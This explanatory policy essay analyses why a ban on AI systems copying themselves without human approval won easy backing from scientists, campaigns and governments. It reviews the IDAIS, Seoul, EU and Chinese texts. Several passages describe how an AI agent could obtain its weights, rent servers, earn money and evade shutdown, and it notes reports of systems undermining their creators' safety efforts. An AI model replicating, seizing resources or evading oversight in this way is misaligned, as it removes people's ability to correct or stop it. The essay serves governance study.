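# Why autonomous AI replication proved politically agreeable as an international red line

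## The replication red line and two explanations for its appeal

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed five "red lines" that no artificial intelligence (AI) system should cross. The first would forbid an AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The others would forbid it to seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers and regulators. The scientists published the list as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers that began in 2023.

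Twenty-four people signed the statement, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The dialogue series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also lists the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. On the second day of the meeting, the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

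Official Chinese safety frameworks later took up the same concern. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that more than 300 prominent figures have now signed, listed self-replication among its examples of limits that states might agree on. Rival governments and competing companies seldom endorse the same restriction on AI this readily. Their readiness could be evidence that self-copying AI is dangerous, or it could show only that a ban on it requires nobody to give anything up.

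### What copying a model involves

A modern AI model is stored as a set of files. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. Any program with access to the weights and enough disk space can copy them with one command, and companies that sell access to a model routinely run many copies at once.

Copied weights do nothing by themselves. Running them takes computers with enough memory and fast processors, and software that loads the weights and does the calculations. A system that acts as well as answering questions also needs a program called scaffolding, which gives the model its instructions, reads the action it proposes and carries that action out. Somebody has to pay for the computers. The engineering can also be awkward. One test sketched in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post by a researcher who worked on early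 tests of this kind, has an AI system spread a model too large for one graphics processor across eight of them, without the usual libraries that automate the job.

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human approval. A copy of the files that isn't running does not count, nor does a copy that an engineer told the system to install. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into obtaining the model's weights, deploying them on new machines, acquiring the money or computing power to run them, and keeping access to those machines while avoiding human control. Obtaining the weights is hardly an obstacle with an open-weight model, since anyone can download them.

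A more demanding idea is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined it as the ability to make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve oneself on new systems, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. They deliberately left out the ability to escape from a developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative about risk if someone stole or leaked the weights. The post on *Autonomous replication and adaptation* describes a scenario in which the system is already in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and a little cash. The system passes if it earns more than it spends, sets up replicas with roughly the resources it started with, and copes when a website it relied on shuts down. Copying is one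 step in ARA, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) calls it an essential one.

Many writers say "autonomous replication" when they mean something close to ARA. The difference matters because the argument for danger rests mostly on ARA, since a copy that cannot pay for its server lasts only until the bill is due. Kinniment and colleagues worried about thousands or millions of copies running for years and spending their earnings on more copies, and perhaps on training better successors. At that scale, even crude crimes such as ransomware and blackmail could do serious harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add an evolutionary argument. Copies that hide well and earn well will outlast the others, so the population drifts towards survival and spread without anyone designing it to, and switching off a server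 no longer stops it. They conclude that replication could bring a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Segerie also helps to lead the Global Call, so this is an advocate's case as well as a survey. UK AISI is more reserved, and says the possible consequences range from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

### What a red line does, and how much it binds

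In diplomacy, a red line is a threat. PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn*, a memo on Russia's war in Ukraine, uses Bruno Tertrais's definition, in which one side announces, mostly in public, that it will respond if an adversary crosses a certain threshold, and hopes this will deter the adversary. The side that draws the line puts its credibility at risk. According to DW's *Political 'red lines'*, doing nothing after a violation can do more damage than the violation itself. That gives the side that drew the line a motive to deny that it was crossed, and a vague threshold makes the denial easier. The Biden administration, for example, warned Israel against a ground offensive in Rafah but later decided that Israel's actions there did not amount to a "major ground operation".

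AI red lines work differently from other red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines them as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". They are not aimed at an adversary, and they usually don't state a response to violations. Each party restrains itself and its own companies, and expects the others to do the same. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Stuart Russell, a Beijing signer, helped write, separates limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what a system may do whatever its user asks. The replication red line is a limit on the system. Developers therefore have to ensure compliance before release, since a fine would come too late if the copies had already spread.

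How binding these commitments are depends on who makes them and in what form. The Beijing document is a scientists' statement and commits no government. AI Safety in China pointed out that Zhipu and ByteDance took on no concrete safety measures when their people signed. A voluntary company pledge goes somewhat further because outsiders can judge the company against a promise about its own conduct, though the company can usually rewrite or drop that promise. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 technology organisations made such pledges. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the Global Call, lists them alongside a ministerial statement from the same summit. In that statement, 27 countries and the European Union undertook to identify thresholds that the most advanced systems must not cross without effective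 safeguards.

That ministerial statement is a political declaration by governments, so breaking it is embarrassing but not unlawful. A treaty creates obligations under international law and may come with inspectors. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Guidelines from the Organization of American States, discussed in Völkerrechtsblog's *Memoranda of (Mis)Understandings (Part II)*, reserve "treaty" for binding agreements, call non-binding ones "political commitments", and exclude "agreed views", in which nobody consents to any future behaviour. The guidelines concern states, but of these categories the Beijing statement is closest to an agreed view.

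### Four reasons why agreement might come easily

The replication red line is easy to understand. The post on *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts it with the Beijing line on power-seeking. It is unclear whether an AI seeks power when it gives a persuasive answer or acquires extra computing capacity for a user's harmless project, whereas self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The act of replicating is easier to identify than the ability to replicate, however. UK AISI needs 20 separate evaluations to measure that ability, and somebody would still have to choose the score at which a model crosses the line.

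The replication red line restricts no current product or military programme. No company advertises a system that copies itself without its owner's knowledge, and routine copying happens with approval. But customers want AI agents to have many of the skills in the replication tests, such as opening a cloud account or installing software on a rented server. Banning the ability to replicate, rather than the act, would therefore restrict existing products.

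Autonomous replication is easy to picture without technical training because a machine that copies itself and spreads beyond human control resembles a virus. A system that subtly misleads its evaluators is harder to picture.

No state claims a right to have AI systems copy themselves without anyone's permission, whereas governments do defend surveillance and weapons as matters of security. A system that did so would escape the control of its own government as well as others. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who signed in Beijing, spoke in an interview eight days after the meeting of "obvious common interests" between countries and named loss of control as an example.

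None of these reasons requires the danger to be real. Even vividness requires only that people can imagine it.

### Two readings of the agreement

Perhaps the parties agreed because they saw a grave shared danger. Xue's remark fits this explanation, and so does Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Forum. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The speech is limited evidence, however, because a conference speech commits its speaker to little.

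Or perhaps they agreed because, in March 2024, the promise didn't require anyone to give anything up. A few months earlier, Kinniment and colleagues had judged the agents they tested far from capable of ARA. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and they mean this as a point in their favour. Russell and the other contributors to the World Economic Forum piece want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and universal, but they add that it must also be non-trivial to comply with if it is to improve safety engineering at all.

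Both explanations can be true. Neighbours who agree to keep no dynamite in a shared cellar may all fear an explosion and also own no dynamite. They would have agreed even without the fear, so their agreement is weak evidence of it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier a party is to sign if it sees a danger than if it sees none. Suppose that 95 in 100 fearful parties and 85 in 100 indifferent ones would sign a promise that requires no sacrifice. The ratio is about 1.1, so a signature is almost no evidence of fear. Suppose that the figures are 50 and 5 for a promise that requires a large sacrifice. Fewer parties sign, but the ratio is 10, so each signature is much stronger evidence. These numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on them. Even a signature that required a sacrifice is evidence only of what the parties believed, and they could be wrong.

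The two explanations predict different wording for the red line. Drafters who feared replication would define what counts as a copy, who may approve one, and how outsiders would check. Drafters who wanted a promise that required little of them would leave a wide exception for approved copying, name no approver and provide no inspection. The Beijing signers did ask for demanding measures, including registration of large training runs, international audits as a condition of market access, and a third of AI research budgets for safety. That suggests real fear among the scientists, though few of them would have had to pay for these measures. Within weeks Zhang Hongjiang, one of the signers, was asking for 10 or 15 per cent, as AI Safety in China noted. If governments and companies kept the prohibition but dropped the audits, that would better fit the explanation that the red line appealed because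 it required little.

Other proposed red lines provide a further test. If parties choose limits according to danger, they should give similar support to limits on equally serious threats, even those that would hurt somebody's business or army. Limits that restrict a product or weapons programme should fail, however serious the harm, if parties choose according to what they would have to give up. Self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or a successor more capable, is the closest available comparison. The Beijing scientists put it in the same sentence as copying, yet developers have strong commercial reasons to want AI that helps build better AI.

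The most telling evidence should come when models can replicate or nearly can, because the line will then begin to constrain those who agreed to it. A developer must then delay a release, pay for safeguards or let inspectors in, and a government must be willing to hold back its own leading companies. Parties who fear the danger are likely to accept at least some of these burdens, while those who signed because it required nothing of them are likely to raise the threshold, interpret "approval" more loosely, or stop mentioning the subject.

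Backing away from the red line is ambiguous evidence, though. A government may sincerely fear replication and still give way because it cannot check whether its rivals are holding back. A shift of attention to other risks is ambiguous too. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a fifth IDAIS statement centred on cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the challenges still ahead. But the signers thought the cyber threat was less than a year away and may have put the nearer danger first. A party that makes sacrifices to uphold the red line gives clearer evidence of concern, provided it would not have adopted the same safeguards anyway. Developers, for example, have good reason to protect their model weights from theft whether or not they believe a model could ever exfiltrate them itself.

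## What the statements, laws and frameworks say

American, European and Chinese government documents all mention AI systems that copy themselves, and so do several statements by scientists. Only the scientists, and a campaign that borrowed their wording, propose to forbid such copying. Governments have treated it as a risk that companies should report or assess, so states agree on much less than scientists do.

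### Before Beijing

The idea is older than the Beijing meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers in California. The 22nd principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has collected 5,720 signatures for the principles, at least 1,200 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

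Principle 22 calls for strict controls on self-copying systems, not a ban. The words "designed to" suggest that the drafters had in mind engineers who build such systems on purpose. They did not specify the controls, and signing commits nobody to adopting any. Their worry was speed, so a system that multiplied quickly would need strict controls even if its owner had approved the copying. In that respect the principle covers more than the later red line, which exempts all approved copying.

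Replication entered US law on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report on their safety testing. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reports had to cover any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, on a short list of subjects that included "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

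That duty was binding, but it covered only the results of tests a company had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested for replication had nothing to report. The list applied only until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on red-team testing. After that, companies would report results under the guidance, whether or not it covered replication. This part of the order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model that could replicate. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

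### The Beijing wording

In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed prohibiting any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Their IDAIS statement covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". If it covered only exact copies, a developer could argue that a copy with a few altered weights was a different system.

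The Beijing wording requires both human approval and human assistance for copying. Later versions of the line drop the words "and assistance", which are an important part of the requirement. Taken literally, the Beijing wording would rule out a system that could install itself on a new machine unaided, even if somebody had approved the copying. This would apply even if the system had never made a copy, because the sentence concerns what a system is able to do.

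To enforce the red lines, the signers put the onus on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross them, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. They wanted the tests ready before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross a line. Six months later in Venice, the same dialogue series, IDAIS, repeated the demand in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. It would have developers prove their case to "domestic authorities" and refers back to the Beijing lines as examples.

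The Beijing signers partly defined what counts as a copy and wrote in some detail about checks, but they didn't say who would have to approve one. On balance, the wording fits worried people writing a one-page list of principles in two days better than it fits people looking for a harmless sentence, who would have had no reason to demand mathematical proof.

The list of signatories from the Beijing meeting on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes the founder of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of RealAI, another Chinese company. The list has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, but Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed in Venice, as did Zhipu's chief scientist.

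### Governments name a risk

Two months after Beijing, ministers at the Seoul summit used very similar language in an intergovernmental statement. It recognises that a model able or inclined to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and it gives autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human approval or permission as one way this might happen. But the ministers used the approval clause to describe a risk. They undertook to identify thresholds and did not say that a model capable of replicating would cross one. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministerial statement, so Chinese and Western governments did not reach agreement on this at Seoul.

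The companies' pledge from the same summit is even vaguer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Zhipu and others promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", as quoted in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Each company picks the risks and the thresholds, so it could keep this promise without testing whether its models can copy themselves.

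The European Union's AI Act became law that summer. Its recital 110 lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks that international discussions had drawn attention to. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals create no duties of their own. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the recital gives a regulator good grounds to ask such a provider about replication. But a provider that tested its model, found that it could replicate and put reasonable safeguards in place would not be breaking the law. Now that the US order is no longer in force, these provisions are the closest that any of these texts comes to binding law on replication.

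On 9 September 2024, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the release, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee wrote that it could not rule out a future in which AI obtains outside resources by itself, replicates, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. It did not define replication or set a limit on it.

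In the second version, from September 2025, the scenario now begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, followed by the acquisition of resources, the copying and the pursuit of power. The committee also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, The Straits Times reported. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treat the document as a guide to how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The document is therefore good evidence of expert opinion close to the government, but it is guidance that companies are not legally required to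 follow.

TC260 published a third version on 14 September 2026, having drafted it with research institutes and companies, again under the regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version keeps the principle on loss of control and has an appendix on the risks of AI agents. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) ties its concern about control to self-improvement and does not mention copying. The committee wrote that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, and called for attention and vigilance over whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

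In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) takes the English edition of version 3.0 as a sign that Beijing was addressing Western readers. That may be right, but TC260 had already supplied an English text of version 1.0.

### Shanghai and the Global Call

The scientists' dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on deception. Its statement warned that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". It called for verifiable red lines on what AI must never do, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Replication is not mentioned in the organisers' summary on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, or in the account in *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, whose chief executive was among the signers. By then the scientists could point to examples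 of deceptive behaviour, and the change of emphasis suggests that they were following the evidence as they saw it.

Replication did appear that month in a more technical document. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, published a voluntary risk framework for developers of general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early warning indicators in several areas, including self-replication. The indicators are useful because they would give developers who adopted the framework something to measure before a model reached the red line. The Beijing statement had asked for such measures but had not supplied them.

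The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025. It calls on governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It names engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and several other dangers, but does not mention replication. The replication example that people cite comes from the FAQ on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site, where the organisers suggest banning the development or deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

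The organisers credit their red line on replication to a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, but their wording is looser than the scientists' own. It omits the word "assistance", so a system may be able to install itself unaided as long as it does so only with permission. It also adds "significantly", which lets a system make small improvements to itself without approval. For replication the organisers cite only the scientists, whereas for human control of nuclear weapons they cite an agreement between the United States and China, and for limits on mass surveillance they cite a recommendation that all 193 UNESCO members adopted.

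The organisers have since held workshops with officials and researchers, and report that the same six areas of risk came up every time. Loss of control is one of them, but replication is not listed separately.

| Text | Date | What it does about replication | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22 | 2017 | Calls for strict controls | Individual signatures |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Makes companies report test results | US law until January 2025 |
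| IDAIS Beijing statement | March 2024 | Forbids it without human approval and assistance | Scientists' proposal |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Names it as a risk | Political declaration |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Leaves the choice of risks to each company | Voluntary pledge |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Summer 2024 | Names it as a risk | Aid to interpreting a binding law |
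| Chinese frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | 2024 and 2025 | Name it as a risk | Official guidance |
| IDAIS Shanghai statement | July 2025 | Calls for red lines on AI behaviour in general | Scientists' proposal |
| Global Call | September 2025 | Gives a ban as an example, outside the main text | Campaign |
| Chinese framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Warns of self-improvement in its preface | Official guidance |

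The strictest wording comes from scientists, who have the least power to enforce it. So far, none of these government-backed texts prohibits autonomous replication. If a ban really required nothing of anyone, governments could easily have agreed to one. Perhaps they saw drawbacks that the scientists did not, or perhaps a general list of risks was the wrong place for a ban and the question never came up.

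### Whether companies endorsed the line

Advocates sometimes count AI companies among the supporters. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* write that major companies have acknowledged the need for red lines, and that company safety frameworks have begun to implement limits on AI behaviour. The OpenAI passage they quote is about halting development of a model with critical cyber-offence abilities, not about replication.

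The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names "industry leaders and executives" among the signers: OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. All of them signed as individuals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not on the campaign's separate list of organisations. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is the only maker of leading commercial models on that list.

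Even Z.ai's signature is not a promise about replication. The organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and warn that their answers may not reflect every signer's views. A person or company could therefore sign the call while thinking the replication example pointless. Z.ai has the best record of the large developers on this issue, since its founder signed in Beijing and its chief scientist signed in Venice, but each signed a scientists' proposal in a personal capacity.

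By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had joined a collective pledge. Its revised version commits them to prevent risks "in frontier fields". Concordia AI points out that the pledge does not define these risks, and that the revision removed an earlier mention of AI agents. Some developers have included replication in their own safety frameworks, but none of the joint texts contains a promise by a company itself to respect the replication line.

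### The approval clause

The texts that would forbid replication make an exception for copying that a human has explicitly approved, because a ban on all copying would outlaw even backups. The exception is broad enough to allow current products.

A company might run a chatbot on 40 machines. When the queue of requests grows on Monday morning, control software starts more machines, loads the model's weights onto each and sends them some of the traffic. In the evening it shuts them down again. The software may start and stop hundreds of copies in a day without anyone looking at any of them. But it follows a rule written by an engineer, which has it add a copy when the queue passes a certain length, use only certain data centres and never exceed 200 copies. That rule is explicit human approval, given once and in advance. The model also doesn't do the copying, since ordinary software moves its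 files. If "approval" meant that a person had to agree to each copy, the service would be in breach the first time the software added one automatically.

In the other case, which is closer to the line, a programmer asks an AI agent to look for bugs in a large body of code. The agent divides the work into eight parts and starts a sub-agent for each, with its own instructions. The sub-agents are usually eight more sessions with a model that the developer is already running, as if eight customers had logged on at once. The model's weights stay where they are and no working copy appears on other computers, so this is not autonomous replication in the usual sense. Under the Beijing wording, however, each sub-agent might count as a new AI system of similar ability.

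If it does, the developer can rely on the approval clause, because its engineers built the feature and decided when the agent may use it. But the programmer asked for help with bugs and may have no idea that sub-agents exist. Whether anyone gave explicit approval depends on whose approval counts, and the texts do not specify whether it is the developer's, the customer's or a regulator's. Chinese guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 come closest to an answer. According to The Straits Times, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions under these guidelines, but a user could have the final say without being asked beforehand.

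The gap matters more if the agent runs on an open-weight model and the programmer has given it a cloud account and told it to use whatever it needs. To finish sooner, the agent could rent a server, download its own weights and install a second copy. This is technically the act the red line is about, but readers could disagree about whether the programmer's instruction counts as approval, since it didn't mention copying.

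A tighter clause could easily require the approver to state in advance how many copies the system may make, where they may run and when they must stop. The chatbot company's scaling rule nearly meets this standard, while "use whatever you need" plainly fails it. So the existing clause doesn't need to be vague to protect ordinary cloud services, and its vagueness mostly protects the uses that are hardest to distinguish from dangerous replication.

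The exception spares current products only if the red line covers acts of replication, but the Beijing statement and the campaign's example both cover the ability to replicate. A company that hosts its own model can require permission before the model copies itself to a new server, but a developer that releases the weights can't enforce this, because anyone who downloads them can remove the requirement. On a literal reading, an open-weight model able to install itself would therefore cross the line on the day of its release. That would be a serious restriction for the Chinese companies that have built their business on open weights, including Z.ai. Z.ai's founder may have read the sentence differently, or may not have expected models to acquire this ability soon.

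### Shared words and separate motives

These texts repeatedly pair AI that copies itself with AI that improves itself or trains other models. "Self-improve or self-replicate" at Asilomar becomes "copy or improve" in Beijing, and the Global Call repeats the Beijing pair with a citation. The European recital lists models that copy themselves beside models that train others. This repetition is solid evidence that the idea spread, but much weaker evidence that many people arrived at it independently. At least ten of the Beijing signers, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Xue Lan, also signed the Global Call, which Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley helped to organise. Counting each text as a separate endorsement would count some of these people twice.

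The origin of the Chinese frameworks is harder to trace. Senior officials heard the Beijing proposal in March 2024, and six months later a committee working under the internet regulator published a scenario in which AI copies itself and seeks power. The proposal may have led to the scenario, but the committee could just as well have taken it from the wider literature on AI risk, where it was already familiar.

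The wording also doesn't show why anyone chose it. The sentence makes no sense without an exception for approved copies, so a drafter who feared runaway copies would have included one, and so would a drafter who only wanted something every company could sign.

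## What drafters, researchers and the public say

Some of the people who drafted these texts have publicly explained their wording. The organisers of the Global Call have been the frankest, mostly in reply to supporters who wanted something stronger.

### How the campaign chose its words

When the call came out in September 2025, readers of an online forum complained that it didn't mention human extinction. Segerie, one of the two lead organisers, answered that the team had hesitated over the word and left it out on purpose, because a text centred on extinction would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The team wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Early reactions from signatories suggested that policymakers and the public found this more concrete, and the loss of control would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

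The organisers therefore toned down the text to win signatures, so its wording is a poor guide to how worried they were. They may have been just as worried as their critics. The signers' reluctance is also ambiguous, since a former president may think extinction unlikely, or may fear it but not want to sign a text that uses the word.

Another reader asked whether the organisers had left superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) off their list of examples for the same reason. The organisers replied that a red line should also cover the systems that lead up to superintelligence, which was why they had one on self-improvement. Their list puts self-improvement and self-replication in the same entry.

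Segerie seems to have been less alarmed by the copying half of that entry. In a discussion of an experiment in which models had copied themselves, he wrote that it showed replication was possible in principle, but that current systems couldn't yet do it at full scale on the internet. Even if replication didn't kill people directly, he added, self-improvement was "only a few inches away" and was the true existential risk. Elsewhere he has argued, compatibly, that replication could bring a permanent loss of control. Still, he was one of the people who put replication on the list, and a good part of its importance to him came from how close it was to self-improvement.

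The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site describes its examples as boundaries that "can command broad international consensus". The organisers expect to find this "lowest common denominator" because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They chose the examples partly because people would agree to them, so agreement on those examples mostly reflects how they were chosen.

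They did not treat replication as remote, though. In arguing for action by the end of 2026, they cited a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation that included forecasts of when AI systems might be able to replicate and spread across the internet. The earliest date was late 2025 and the median was 2027.

The signatures also came slowly, and the call took seven months even though it didn't endorse a specific red line. Some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Segerie's more cautious estimate was far too short as well.

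### Six areas of risk

The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The organisers write that these areas "surfaced independently" each time, but this overstates the independence, since they convened the workshops themselves and many participants presumably knew about the call.

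One of these workshops took place in London on 4 December 2025, during the Athens Roundtable conference. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. The Future Society, which co-organised the campaign, published a summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The summary also has headings for critical infrastructure and human rights, so the six areas are a selection from what people raised.

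Replication appears once in the London summary, under loss of control, in a passage about deceptive systems that might try to copy themselves or avoid shutdown. Participants discussed several red lines on loss of control, but none banned copying. They considered banning systems that update their own weights in real time, banning hidden communication between systems, and denying advanced models access to the machines that host them and to large financial or cloud services.

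When these experts discussed prevention, they focused on the resources that copying needs rather than on the copying itself. Cutting off access to cloud services would make replication much harder, because a system that can't rent a server has nowhere to put its copy. But it would also restrict far more products than a ban on unapproved copying.

They also doubted such a restriction would hold. A capable model might find a back door in its hosting environment, or persuade someone to get the computing power for it. They expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. An approval clause that doesn't say who must approve would make that claim easy.

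The organisers had asked which risks should never be permitted, and replication was evidently not the first that participants thought of. They may have considered a ban on it too obvious to need discussion. The Future Society also cautions that the listed ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

### Russell's tests for a red line

Stuart Russell proposed a red line on replication before the Beijing meeting. Fortune (2023) reported in September that he wanted governments worldwide to ban certain "unallowable behaviors" by AI systems, and replication was the first example.

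Russell gave his reasons that December in evidence to a US Senate forum (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). He argued that developers should have to prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, but that "safe" is too vague a requirement. He suggested that regulators could begin with obviously unacceptable behaviours, such as self-replication, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people.

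Russell's red lines include defamation as well as self-replication, though nobody expects defamation to end civilisation. He seems to have picked behaviours that everyone would recognise as wrong, whatever their scale. His aim was to make developers prove that their systems would comply. To show that a system will never copy itself or libel anyone, a developer has to understand and control it far better than developers now do. He called the research this would force on them "an important side-effect", and said that keeping to the red lines was necessary for safety but not sufficient.

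Russell also told the senators that agreement should be possible because every state has a clear interest in keeping AI under human control. He compared it to the agreements on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. His argument is close to the explanation that no state claims a right to uncontrolled copying.

By March 2025 he and eight colleagues had turned the idea into three criteria in a World Economic Forum piece. The behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should do severe harm and offend widely shared norms, and the rule should apply the same way across places, times and contexts. "No self-replication" is the first of their nine examples and has no approval clause. They argue that copying undermines human control and can amplify harm, particularly if the system evades attempts to shut it down.

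They admit that some of their own examples of red lines fail. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective help depends on the user's intent and knowledge. Defamation law differs between countries, and so do the groups that discrimination law protects. They mention no such problem with self-replication, although they stress that listing a red line doesn't mean they want it in law.

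None of these criteria concerns how likely the harm is, so a severe and obviously wrong behaviour could meet them even if it were extremely unlikely. Help with a biological weapon might be more dangerous than replication but meet them less well, simply because it is harder to define. Replication's strong fit with the criteria shows that it suits an agreement, but is only weak evidence about the size of the risk.

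The exception is their demand that compliance be difficult, "well beyond simple output filters". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by supporters of the campaign, asks whether developers can prove that their systems will not cross a given red line. For many current language models, its answer is "probably they cannot", and it says developers who cannot should redesign their systems. Enforcing the replication line this way would keep many existing models off the market. The prohibition is easy for governments and companies to accept only without the requirement for proof, which the government texts left out.

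Russell may have meant countries to agree on the easy part first. Faggella's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* summarises an interview in which Russell discussed how countries might begin with principles they already share and take on harder problems later. In Paris in February 2026 he also pointed to test results, calling them "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). The article illustrated his concerns with AI agents that escape human control or plot to do so. Such results may have strengthened his case, but he had proposed the red line in 2023, when researchers still judged the agents they tested far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation.

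### What the Beijing participants feared

None of the Beijing participants seems to have published a detailed account of how the group chose its five red lines. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the statement came from one day of talks on research and regulation. That is very little time to agree on five prohibitions, though someone may have circulated a draft beforehand.

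The signers' stated motive was fear of catastrophe. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) quotes them comparing their task with the cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio said afterwards that the leading AI countries needed to work together to "avoid future catastrophic outcomes".

Andrew Yao went further at a conference in Shanghai four months later. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote him as saying that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He attributed the danger to the power of these systems and didn't mention copying.

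Two other Chinese signers had worried about human control of AI for years before the Beijing meeting. Xue Lan chaired a government advisory body that in 2021 published norms for keeping AI under human control at all times. Fu Ying led work on a 2019 set of principles that included controllability. Their earlier work makes it less likely that they signed only for show.

The Chinese government's motives may be different. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to study the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that these experts helped build as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. They conclude that the experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. If officials saw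 the red lines in the same way, the concern about catastrophe came from the scientists, and officials welcomed a proposal that gave China a voice and required little of it.

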